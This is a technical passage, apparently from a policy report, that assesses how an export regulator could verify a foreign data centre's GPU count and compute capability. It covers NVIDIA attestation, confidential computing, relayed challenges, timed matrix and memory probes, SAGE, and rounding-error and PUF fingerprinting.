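Attestation would also expose replica servers like those in the indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, because a replica with a copied serial-number sticker has no key to sign a report. Anyone passing off a replica as real would then need a live connection to a real GPU.

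### Limits set in fuses, firmware and the driver

Vendors can hold a chip below its full speed at several levels, and attestation covers some of these levels better than others.

Limits set in fuses are the best protected, because the measurements include the fuses. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company permanently disables faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the new values as valid, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation. NVIDIA's remedy is a newer driver that accepts the new values. A successful result with that driver therefore shows that the fuses are in a state NVIDIA permits, but not which state or how many memory channels remain enabled.

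If the official knows that a signed firmware release contains a limit, a match also confirms that the limit was present at the moment of measurement. The operator can still load a different signed release later, because part of the GPU's firmware arrives with the driver each time the driver loads. If NVIDIA made a mistake like the one in its 2021 test driver for the RTX 3060, the faulty release would also have valid reference measurements. The official could reject it by version number once someone had noticed the fault.

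GPU attestation does not protect a limit set in the kernel driver, even though the report includes "driver" measurements. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes compiling and loading a modified kernel driver and finding that verification still passed. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself, which runs on the host's processor, where the GPU cannot inspect it. An operator with only software access can therefore remove any limit that exists solely in the driver and still obtain a valid report.

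### Confidential computing and the host's attestation

Checking the driver requires a second attestation, from the host's processor. Confidential computing, a set of processor and GPU features that protect a workload from the host's software, provides one. A cloud customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor measures what the virtual machine loads at launch and signs the result. Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

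The two attestations connect through the driver, which now runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

1. The processor's signed report identifies the virtual machine's starting software.
2. That software admits only an approved driver. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot for this purpose, because it then loads only drivers signed by the maker of the Linux distribution.
3. The driver verifies the GPU's certificates and agrees on a shared secret with the GPU.
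4. The driver and the GPU derive from that secret all the keys that protect traffic between them.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Someone must then set the GPU to a "ready" state before it accepts work.

Putting the processor's and GPU's reports in one file does not prove that they belong together. Intel's service verifies the processor's report, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA and returns both results in a single token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for such tokens on Microsoft's cloud. An optional field records whether all components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The scheme assumes that the set of devices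 never changes after start-up. The operator's platform must block the addition of another GPU, because a result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected.

Confidential computing also restricts the host's access to the GPU's internals. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by trying to read every four-byte field in the 16-megabyte region through which the host accesses the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million fields. With confidential computing off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned non-zero values. With it on, only 1,042 fields did, or 0.02 per cent. They could not determine what every one of these fields does, because NVIDIA does not document them.

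With the mode off, the official can still get a signed identity and firmware measurements, because NVIDIA supports attestation for GPUs outside confidential virtual machines. But the processor no longer attests to the driver, the link to the GPU is unencrypted, and the host's administrators can freely change the GPU's registers. A signed report then shows that the operator has access to a genuine GPU somewhere, but not how the host has configured it or whether a given program is using it.

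Commercial confidential computing serves a cloud customer who controls the virtual machine and distrusts the host. The official's purpose is different, and the data centre in Malaysia may control both the virtual machine and the host. The processor's report would help the official only if they had approved a particular virtual machine in advance and required the data centre to run it. The operator could also turn the GPU's confidential mode off again, and the change would take effect at the next reset.

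The processor side also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's schemes and point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Intel's sample token for a combined attestation lists the Intel processor platform as "OutOfDate", with six security advisories. Intel's service still issued the token, so the verifier has to decide whether to accept such a machine.

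### Relayed challenges

Even if every signature is valid, the chip that signed the report may not be the one the official is asking about. An operator can forward the official's nonce over the internet to a genuine H100 in another country and return its report. That report passes verification because the nonce is fresh, the certificates lead to NVIDIA and the measurements match.

In a cuckoo attack, a genuine security module responds from a device other than the one being examined. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes how earlier work divided the defence into two checks. Ordinary attestation performs the existence check, which establishes that a genuine module is responding. A residence check must then show that the module is in the device being examined, and NVIDIA's attestation token does not include one.

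One remedy is to know in advance which key should sign the response. *SGXIO* (2017) proposes this for a protected program that relies on its computer's security chip. Whoever sets up the system gives the program that chip's public key. An export licence could similarly list GPU identifiers. An operator could then no longer substitute an unlisted chip, but a listed H100 that has left Malaysia would still pass if it remained online.

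Other designs tie the response to one machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected components on the same host derive the same secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the nonce, and the other can decrypt it only if both are on the same machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. It binds a confidential virtual machine's report to evidence from a security chip on the server, so that both must come from the same chassis.

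These designs bind parts of the host to each other. Extending them to a GPU requires an equally firm link between the GPU and its host. The session keys of confidential computing provide part of that link, since the measured driver can identify the GPU it is communicating with. However, encryption does not limit distance, so a host could in principle relay the encrypted messages to a GPU elsewhere. Relaying them would add a delay, which the official could try to measure.

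Even without a relay, an operator can mislead the official about what work is being done by attesting with one GPU and training a model on the GPU beside it. Confidential computing can tie one program to one GPU, but that does not show how much capacity a whole building has.

### Chips that never sign

Distinct identifiers make attestation useful for counting GPUs. If the official sends 700 fresh nonces and receives valid reports from 700 different GPUs, the operator can reach at least 700 genuine GPUs, because one chip cannot sign as another. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so this would take at least 88 requests. The fake suppliers who inflated io.net's figures would have found this check much harder to pass than a query to their own machines.

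The 700 signatures show only that the operator has at least 700 chips. A regulator with an aggregate threshold needs an upper bound, and the signatures would look the same if the operator had left another 300 chips disconnected.

NVIDIA's records could narrow this gap, since the company knows which device certificates it has issued and presumably which customers bought most of the chips. An official with those records could ask why 300 of the 1,000 GPUs sold to the data centre never respond. The missing chips might be broken, in storage, resold or running in another building. The signatures do not show which, but the records give the official a reason to inspect the site.

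### AMD, Intel and open designs

AMD and Intel both offer signed reports for confidential virtual machines. On AMD's processors, a separate Secure Processor signs them. According to Google Cloud, all the virtual machines on a server share this component and the host can restrict their access to it, which gives the operator another way to delay a report.

AMD and Intel have also designed extensions, called SEV-TIO and TDX Connect respectively, that let a virtual machine admit a GPU into its protected area. The processor authenticates the GPU, checks its measurements and encrypts the connection between them. These extensions use common standards, so they could work with GPUs from any vendor that supports those standards. According to Gu and colleagues, the Linux kernel gained initial support for the encrypted connection and for device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow.

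Caliptra is an open-source design for the part of a chip that holds its identity key and measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it with the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Outside experts can check the design for flaws, unlike NVIDIA's closed equivalent, but they cannot tell from it whether a manufacturer built the design faithfully into a given chip. The Open Compute Project also publishes a format for device evidence, whose set of claims it calls "intentionally minimalistic". Like NVIDIA's token, this kind of evidence covers identity and firmware, so the verifier would still have to infer the chip's compute capability.

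### Trust in the vendor

Every check in NVIDIA's scheme depends on NVIDIA, which puts the identity keys into the chips, signs the certificates, publishes the reference measurements and answers the revocation queries. Verifying a report locally removes only part of this dependence. Intel's service, for example, can run NVIDIA's verification software locally but still gets the reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA.

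If NVIDIA wanted to deceive a verifier, or if a government compelled it to, it could certify a device with false properties or publish reference measurements for altered firmware. An intruder who stole the company's signing keys could do the same. A matching hash shows only that the firmware is NVIDIA's. Most of that firmware is closed-source, so the verifier has to trust the company's account of what it does, including whether it enforces a limit.

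Having to trust the manufacturer's keys is a bigger problem for some verifiers than for others. A US export official can require NVIDIA, an American company, to hand over records and can punish it for lying, although NVIDIA profits from the sales the official polices. A Chinese inspector checking American data centres under a treaty has no such power and would probably reject evidence that depends on an American company's keys.

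NVIDIA states that its attestation service collects the IP addresses and unique identities of the GPUs it verifies. This is useful for export enforcement, since a GPU identity that appears on an unexpected network may indicate a diverted chip. But a foreign data centre may be wary of a company under US jurisdiction holding a log of its hardware. It can avoid this by not using the service, unless a rule or contract requires it.

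## Experiments that measure capability by timed computation

A device query returns performance figures that the operator can change, and an attestation token contains no such figures. A verifier can instead send the chip a task that only sufficiently powerful hardware can finish by a deadline, then check the answer and how long it took. An operator who controls only the software cannot make the chip multiply faster than its circuits allow.

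The task has to depend on a nonce, or the operator could prepare the answer in advance. The verifier must know the least amount of work that can produce the answer and be able to check the answer with a much smaller computer. The verifier also has to measure the delay on its own clock, because the operator controls every clock on the host.

### A test with two large matrices

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, is well suited to timed tests of a chip's capability. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which it accounts for over 90 per cent of a large language model's floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs multiply matrices in specialised units called tensor cores, and the H100's TPP of about 15,800 depends on them. The chip's ordinary cores perform only 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which would give a TPP of about 2,100.

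Suppose the verifier wants evidence that a TPP of at least 4,800 is available. It asks for the product of two square matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the size that Monfared and colleagues used on an H100. Each of the 32,768² entries in the product takes 32,768 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is:

2 × 32,768³ ≈ 70.4 trillion operations

At 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the rate that corresponds to a TPP of 4,800, the product takes 234.6 milliseconds. A correct answer within 234 milliseconds therefore shows that more than 300 trillion operations per second were available. An H100 at its theoretical peak would take about 71 milliseconds.

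The exchange could run like this:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed and starts its clock.
2. The operator's hardware expands the seed into two matrices, multiplies them and computes a hash of the product.
3. The operator returns the hash, and the verifier stops the clock.
4. The operator sends the product itself.
5. The verifier confirms that the product matches the hash, then checks that the multiplication is correct.

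The operator has to send the hash first because the product is so large. With 32-bit entries, the product takes up about 4.3 gigabytes, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator can no longer change the product after sending the hash.

For the last step, Monfared and colleagues use a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Call the two matrices A and B and the claimed product C. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

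A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. If C has a wrong entry, they differ for at least half of all possible columns r. The wrong entry multiplies one position in r. If the rest of r is fixed, changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the error in the result, so the error can be zero for at most one of the two values. One round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and five rounds miss it with probability at most 1/32.

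Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 6 × 32,768² operations. Five rounds take about 32 billion operations, some 2,000 times fewer than the full product, and an ordinary server can do that quickly. Twenty rounds would reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million and still take about 500 times fewer operations than the full product. The verifier must not reveal r before it has the hash, because an operator who knew r could construct a false matrix that passes.

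Because GPUs round their results, the two sides' answers can differ slightly even when the operator has computed everything correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting small differences or using exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Exact arithmetic on large numbers suits tensor cores poorly because they use short number formats. Accepting small differences is simpler, but too wide a tolerance would let an operator calculate in a coarser 8-bit format, which an H100 handles twice as fast.

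The figure of 70.4 trillion operations also assumes the textbook method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to replace eight half-size matrix multiplications with seven. Using his method once saves an eighth of the multiplications, so in theory a chip with a TPP of about 4,200 could meet the deadline. The extra additions and memory traffic offset part of the saving, but an operator can apply the method more than once. A careful verifier would therefore set an earlier deadline, which an H100 is fast enough to meet.

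### Four probes for GPU activity

Monfared and colleagues designed tests, which they call probes, to find out whether a GPU is busy with other work, such as running a language model, when the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU's firmware. Each probe puts a load on a particular part of the chip.

| Probe | Part of the GPU under load | Tested on | Solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Ordinary cores and memory | T4 | Vary widely |
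| Sequential delay function | Ordinary cores | T4 | Nearly constant |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Vary widely |
| Memory residency | High-bandwidth memory | H100 | Depend on where the data are |

The T4 is a small NVIDIA data-centre GPU from 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The hash search resembles cryptocurrency mining. The verifier sends a random value, and the GPU tries inputs until a hash of the random value and the input falls below a target. A lower target makes success rarer and the search longer. The hash function, Argon2id, uses a lot of memory for each attempt, here 1 megabyte per thread, so the search is slow on processors without fast memory.

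Each attempt has the same small, independent chance of success, so solve times should follow an exponential distribution, and the times for 1,000 solutions on the T4 did. A slow GPU sometimes solves a puzzle sooner than a fast one by luck, so the verifier has to time a series of puzzles. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least about 20 and give a statistical test for whether the GPU's rate reaches a required minimum.

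That test is lenient towards slow devices. Suppose the verifier uses 20 puzzles and accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing a device that just reaches the minimum rate. Such a device takes 20 time units on average to solve them, but the test allows almost 28. A device with only 70 per cent of the required rate would pass nearly half the time. To establish a lower bound on a device's rate, the verifier should use another of their formulas, which gives the lowest rate consistent with the results. If a device solves 20 puzzles in a fixed period, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is at least about 13 per period.

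The sequential delay function makes the GPU square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Here g is the starting number and T is the number of squarings, about a million in the tests run alongside language models. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. Someone who knew the prime factors of N could take a shortcut, so the operator must not know them. The GPU also returns a short proof, which the verifier can check without repeating the squarings.

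To load the whole GPU, Monfared and colleagues ran many chains in parallel. On the T4, solve times for 256 chains varied much less than in the hash search and rose almost in proportion to T. Total throughput rose as they added chains until the cores were full, then levelled off. However, a fast result need not come from a GPU, because a special-purpose chip with faster arithmetic units can finish such chains sooner, as *PoSME* (2026), a proposal for a delay function that also requires memory, notes. The squarings also run on the ordinary cores, so their speed is weak evidence of a TPP that depends on tensor cores.

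The matrix probe extends the multiplication test by having the GPU derive and multiply new pairs of matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target. Solve times on the H100 again followed an exponential distribution. The verifier can adjust the average amount of work, but a GPU can again answer quickly by luck, so a fixed number of multiplications measures speed more clearly.

### Slowdowns beside language models

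Monfared and colleagues then ran the probes while language models were using the same GPU. On the T4, they ran the hash search on an otherwise idle GPU, alongside TinyLlama, which used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and alongside Qwen2.5-7B, which used about 9 gigabytes. TinyLlama delayed the solutions moderately, and Qwen2.5-7B delayed them more.

The tests of the delay function also included a version of Llama 2 that occupied about 12 gigabytes. The slowdown depended on how much each model used the ordinary cores, since some models run mostly on the tensor cores. The matrix probe on the H100 showed the reverse, with the longest delays when it ran beside models that used the tensor cores heavily. A verifier that combined the delay function and the matrix probe could in principle tell what kind of work is competing with the test.

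These experiments show that other work on a GPU slows the probes when nobody tries to hide that work. An operator who wanted to hide a language model could pause it when a puzzle arrives, or solve the puzzle on a second GPU. Frequent puzzles would make the operator lose more computing time to pauses, but they wouldn't stop the operator from using a second GPU. For the hash and delay-function probes, a program on the host issued the puzzles and measured the times through CUDA. In the Malaysian data centre, that program would belong to the operator.

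### The 60-gigabyte memory test

Pausing other work helps much less against the memory probe, because the GPU must already hold certain data when the challenge arrives. The verifier first sends a large block of random data, which the operator has to keep in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. The operator can't compress random data or regenerate them from a short formula. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends nonces, and the GPU must return a hash that depends on the nonces and the stored data. If the data are in the host's memory, they must first travel over the slower PCIe connection.

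Monfared and colleagues stored 60 gigabytes on an H100 and took 550 measurements. Responses were more than 350 milliseconds slower when the data were in host memory than in the GPU's own memory. This gap is much larger than the usual variation in delay on a long internet connection, so a distant verifier could detect it. The gap also remained visible when they ran the test remotely and when the GPU read through the data shortly before the challenge.

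The test was repeated alongside several language models. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the GPU's memory together with the 60 gigabytes of test data, so some of that data spilled into host memory and the response was visibly late. An operator could pass by keeping all the test data in GPU memory, but the model would then run more slowly.

The slow case in these measurements always used host memory, but an operator could also keep the data on a neighbouring GPU. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, carries up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H100, so moving 60 gigabytes would take at least 133 milliseconds. That delay should still be detectable, but it leaves a smaller margin than 350 milliseconds.

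### Overheads and missing error rates

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead of each probe over ten minutes while language models ran continuously. The three computing probes, which also ran continuously, raised power consumption, took memory from the models and noticeably reduced how many words the models produced per second. The memory probe issued challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed.

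The memory probe has low overhead only if the operator's own work fits in the memory that the test data leave free, which is about 20 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte H100. A small model can run in that space at full speed, but many of the models companies buy H100s to run would not fit.

The paper describes the measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage", not proofs, and does not claim that the probes withstand a determined operator. It leaves formal thresholds for each type of hardware to future work and gives no false-positive or false-negative rates, so a regulator can't tell how often the probes would flag an honest data centre or miss a dishonest one. The 350-millisecond gap is large enough that the error rate for plain host memory is probably low. The distributions are closer together for the slowdowns measured alongside language models, so a regulator would need measured error rates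 there before imposing any penalty.

### What a fast answer shows

A correct answer before the deadline is good evidence for a lower bound on compute capability, because the operator cannot appear faster than all the hardware it can use combined. But the bound applies to all the hardware behind the connection, which may be more than one chip.

Matrix multiplication is easy to divide among chips because each can compute some of the columns. One of NVIDIA's reduced H20 chips, at about 148 trillion operations per second, would need about 476 milliseconds for the test. Two together, at 296 trillion, would just miss the 234-millisecond deadline, but three could meet it. The verifier would then have correct evidence of 300 trillion operations per second but might wrongly conclude that a single chip with a TPP above 4,800 had performed them.

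A verifier who uses the test to count chips can make the opposite mistake and count too many. At its theoretical peak, an H100 could complete three of these multiplications in a row in 213 milliseconds. If the verifier sends 700 seeds at once with a deadline of 234 milliseconds, the operator might be able to answer them all with only 234 H100s. To prevent one H100 from answering twice, the verifier would have to set the deadline below 142 milliseconds, the least time an H100 could take for two multiplications. Even then, a faster chip could stand in for several H100s. The test measures total computing speed, so the verifier needs another source for the number of chips.

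Network delay makes such deadlines hard to use from far away. A message from Washington to Malaysia and back takes roughly a quarter of a second, which is longer than the deadline. Monfared and colleagues allow for network delay in their thresholds, but an operator could exploit the allowance by answering from hardware closer to the verifier. A longer task is safer. A hundred multiplications at 300 trillion operations per second take about 23 seconds, so a quarter of a second adds only about 1 per cent. If each pair of matrices depends on the hash of the previous product, the operator also has to do the multiplications in order. After all the hashes have arrived, the verifier can choose a few of the products at random and request them.

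The chip that does the computation may also be in another country. Monfared and colleagues argue that slower processors and remote clusters cannot efficiently imitate a local GPU's tensor cores. This is true of ordinary processors but not of a remote H100, which has the same tensor cores as a local one. The seed and the hash are tiny, so relaying them adds only network delay, which is easier to hide in a longer task. In their comparison of the probes, Monfared and colleagues rate the difficulty of outsourcing the matrix puzzle as medium, although they describe its resistance as "very high" in the text. Timing the network delay can set an upper limit on how far away the chip is, but it requires short exchanges instead of long calculations.

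Monitoring the data centre's connections would address relaying more directly. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. They designed this to stop an operator from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work. It should also expose relayed challenges, because the challenge would have to leave the building and the answer come back. They have specified the equipment and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

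Within these limits, a timed test can detect problems that attestation misses. A rented seventh of an H100 can pass attestation but would be far too slow to meet a deadline based on the whole chip. An inspector could also use a timed test to find out whether a room full of labelled servers can compute anything. The test is of little use, however, for chips just above a threshold. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 would have to run at 96 per cent of its theoretical peak to demonstrate 4,800, and real programs rarely run that close to peak.

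### What a slow answer leaves open

A slow answer does not establish an upper bound on a chip's capability. Even without capping the clock, an operator can run other work at the same time or wait before sending the result. An honest operator's answers may also be slow for ordinary reasons, such as running the test alongside a language model. Repeating the test doesn't help, since an operator can cause the same delay every time.

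A verifier might try to prevent this by giving the chip so much work that it has no capacity left. If the chip's peak rate is P and it completes assigned work at rate r, at most P − r remains for anything else. But the verifier can't calculate P − r without knowing P, which is what an upper-bound test is supposed to find.

An operator could limit the assigned work on an H100 to 297 trillion operations per second and use up to 692 trillion more per second for its own programs during the test. The chip would look fully occupied and just under the 4,800 threshold.

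Filling the memory has the same weakness. Test data of 60 gigabytes would leave 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100 and 81 free on a 141-gigabyte H200. A fast response shows that the chip has at least 60 gigabytes of fast memory, but not how much more it has.

Assigned work becomes much more useful once the verifier has identified the chip by other means, such as attestation or inspection. The verifier can then take P and the memory size from the data sheet and calculate how much capacity the assigned work leaves, which limits what else the operator can do with the chip during the test.

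Keeping expensive chips busy with pointless multiplications for long periods would be costly. Baker and colleagues describe a check that could use the operator's own declared work instead. The verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and compares the results. The scheme also restricts how the operator may set up the run, for example by requiring that the starting values and the order of training data be verifiably random. If the verifier knows the chips' speed and the confirmed work accounts for nearly all their capacity, the chips have little capacity left for undeclared work.

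### SAGE and its assumptions about the host

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a timed check for GPUs whose specifications the verifier knows. The check is meant to let users confirm that their program runs unaltered on an NVIDIA A100, even if an attacker has taken over the host's operating system. It does not depend on a secret key in the GPU.

It builds on older work for ordinary processors, including SWATT for small embedded devices and Pioneer for Intel's Pentium 4. In these schemes, a program computes a checksum of its own code while the verifier times it. If an attacker changes the program, either the checksum comes out wrong or the attacker has to add instructions to fake the right one, which takes extra time.

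In SAGE, the verifier is a small program in an enclave, a region of the host's Intel processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. The verifier sends each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors a fresh random value. The GPU program then computes a checksum of its own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the checksum so far, so an attacker cannot predict where it will read next. The program is also designed to occupy every arithmetic unit and register, so that an attacker has no idle part of the chip to use.

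If the checksum is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. Running a user's program this way added less than 5 per cent to its execution time if it originally took more than about 14 milliseconds.

Ivanov and colleagues tested several versions of the checksum:

| Version | Share of the A100's peak | Average run time | Time to verify on the Intel server |
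|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0.4941 s | 102 s |
| Basic, with one extra instruction | 98% | 0.4977 s | 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 75% | 0.1309 s | 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 100% | 12.40 s | 2,337 s |

The alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the basic version's average run time. With one extra instruction in the loop, even the fastest reported run took 0.4966 seconds and triggered the alarm. An estimated 0.5 per cent of honest runs would also exceed the threshold, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

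This precision applies only to the basic version, which does not stop every attack. An attacker could keep an intact copy of the program for the checksum to read while running an altered copy elsewhere in memory. Self-modifying code is supposed to prevent this by rewriting some of its own instructions in each round, but the A100 must then keep reloading instructions and runs at only 75 per cent of its peak, leaving idle time, some of which an attacker could use. The inner loop removes the idle time, but the host processor then needs almost 40 minutes to recompute the checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They think NVIDIA could do better because it knows the hardware.

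SAGE's assumptions exclude the kind of operator that worries an export regulator, a data centre that controls its own driver and hardware. The verifier must already know the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, and someone trustworthy must manage the hardware. The 2023 paper defends against remote attackers who can change software. An earlier version, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), allowed the attacker physical access to the server but assumed that NVIDIA's driver and runtime software could be trusted.

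The timing also relies on having the verifier and the GPU in the same machine. Ordinary variation on a long internet connection would hide the 0.2-millisecond gap between the limit and the minimum time with the extra instruction. Messages between the host processor and the GPU take only about 500 nanoseconds. To stop an attacker from relaying the challenge, Ivanov and colleagues propose choosing the checksum's length so that a network delay would exceed the permitted margin. If the machine has several GPUs, they check the fastest first and keep each one under control while checking the next. The official in Washington could use this arrangement only by trusting an enclave in the operator's own server.

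Hardware attestation has since become the main commercial method of establishing trust in a GPU, beginning with NVIDIA's H100. Ivanov and colleagues regard attestation and timing as complementary, because an attacker would have to defeat both the key in the chip and the timing. Other researchers have continued to look for software methods. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) protects GPU programs by analysing their code before it runs, without a timed checksum. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) returns to timing and cites earlier theoretical work on when such schemes are provably secure. The conditions include memory contents that the attacker cannot compress and firm limits on computing time.

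*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a timing test that needs no vendor key or special hardware, so an ordinary cloud tenant can run it. The test measures delays in the GPU's memory system and combines them with evidence about the machine's location. The pattern of delays is meant to help recognise a particular GPU and does not establish how much it can compute.

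## Experiments that recognise a chip by its physical behaviour

A timed test measures how fast the hardware behind a connection can work, but it cannot identify the chip that did the work. Researchers have tried to identify chips by their fingerprints, which are measurable traits of a chip's behaviour. Rounding errors in a chip's arithmetic can reveal its model, and slight manufacturing differences can distinguish two chips of the same model. Neither kind of fingerprint requires a secret key in the chip.

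### Rounding errors and the chip's model

Computers store many numbers only approximately, so the order in which a program adds them can change the result. Just above 2,048, the most common 16-bit format can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones first and then 2,048 gives 2,050.

Software libraries split up the long sums in matrix multiplication differently depending on the GPU and the size of the task, which changes the rounding errors. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) uses these errors as a fingerprint, intended to make a stolen AI model useless on unapproved hardware. The program passes a fixed input through a small neural network several times, with a different number of copies of the input in each batch. Rounding makes the outputs differ slightly between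 batches, and the program hashes the differences.

GPUs of the same model gave the same fingerprint when they ran the same software version. But some different models among the 17 products that Clifford and colleagues list also shared a fingerprint. The multiprocessor counts in this table come from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Products with the same fingerprint | Active multiprocessors in each |
|---|---|
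| A40, RTX A6000, RTX 3090 Ti | 84 |
| L40S, RTX 6000 Ada | 142 |
| RTX A4000, RTX 4000 Ada (older software only) | 48 |

No two products with different numbers of multiprocessors shared a fingerprint, so the libraries probably divide the sums according to that number. If so, the fingerprint carries some information that NVIDIA's attestation token lacks. It might distinguish the two versions of the H100, but probably not the large-server H100 from an H200, which has the same number of multiprocessors but more and faster memory. It also does not show whether a product was made for data centres, like the A40, for workstations, like the RTX A6000, or for games, like the RTX 3090 Ti. The intended market matters under the export rules for some chips below 4,800 TPP.

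The fingerprint also changes with the software. The RTX A6000 had three fingerprints under different software versions, so a verifier would have to prescribe a version and trust the operator to run it. If the library gets the number of multiprocessors from the driver, an operator who falsifies that number might also change the fingerprint.

Monfared and colleagues propose adding this kind of fingerprint to their 60-gigabyte memory test. The GPU would use its rounding fingerprint as a key to scramble the test data, so a different GPU model would produce different data and return the wrong hash. They call this "not a secure binding" and accept that another GPU of the same model would pass. Because the input is fixed, an operator could also compute the fingerprint once on the right GPU model and copy it to a different one.

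Software can also imitate another chip's rounding, because rounding follows fixed rules. Clifford and colleagues expect software imitation of hardware differences to be inefficient, often by orders of magnitude, so a deadline could expose a weak chip imitating a strong one. But someone evading an export threshold would make a strong chip imitate a weak one, and the strong chip has spare speed to offset the inefficiency. Clifford and colleagues also warn that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round any of their mechanisms.

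### Recognising the GPU behind a language model

A customer who pays for a language model's answers usually can't run a test program on the provider's GPU. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to identify the GPU from the answers alone. Many services can return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words, and rounding errors leave patterns in the bits of these numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the patterns.

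In one test, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the calculation software. With 256 requests, it was right 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for random guessing. In a second test, which used rented cloud GPUs and the kind of software that commercial services run, it was right 99.1 per cent of the time across 16 combinations.

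To get these results, the customer must know the model and have samples of its output from every candidate GPU. Batch size also affects the patterns, so each common size needs its own analysis. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on an unfamiliar language model only for identifying the number format. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 per cent, with 25 per cent expected by chance. Even with a known model, their methods could not distinguish between two older products, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti.

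A provider that wants to hide its hardware can add random noise to the numbers it returns. The method therefore works better for a customer checking on a careless or mildly dishonest provider than for an official dealing with an operator who expects the test.

### Differences between chips of the same model

Two H200s share a design, but manufacturing leaves some of their transistors and wires slightly faster than others. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns such differences into a response that even the manufacturer cannot deliberately reproduce in another chip. In an arbiter PUF, a signal travels along two paths designed to be equally fast, and the circuit records on which path it arrives first. Other PUFs read the pattern of zeros and ones in memory cells when the power comes on. Clifford and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found such a pattern in NVIDIA GPUs, but did not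 base their own tests on it. G-PUF, which Forlin and colleagues presented in 2020, derives a GPU's signature from its errors.

Much of the later work on GPUs concerns online privacy, because a website that can recognise a visitor's graphics chip can track the visitor without cookies. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) introduced a way to recognise the chip through the browser's drawing functions. The web page gives one of the GPU's execution units a demanding task and the others a quick one, so the total time depends mainly on the chosen unit. Repeating this for different units gives a series of times that reflects their relative speeds.

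In an expanded version from 2026, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues report tests on more than 2,500 devices. Adding GPU timings to ordinary browser data increased the median time they could track a device by up to two-thirds. They also tested whether a website could use the method to catch impostors who copy a victim's browser details. When the check was strict enough to catch 99 per cent of impostors, the website could skip the second login step on only 19.4 per cent of genuine visits. A regulator would face a similar trade-off between missing substituted chips and raising false alarms.

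Newer browsers let web pages run general calculations on the GPU, so a page can directly observe a race between threads, the many small sequences of instructions that a GPU runs at once. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren made threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time and recorded the order in which they got it. On six identical PCs with NVIDIA GPUs, their method was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and about 1.5 times as accurate in the Chrome browser. They left the effect of elapsed time to future work.

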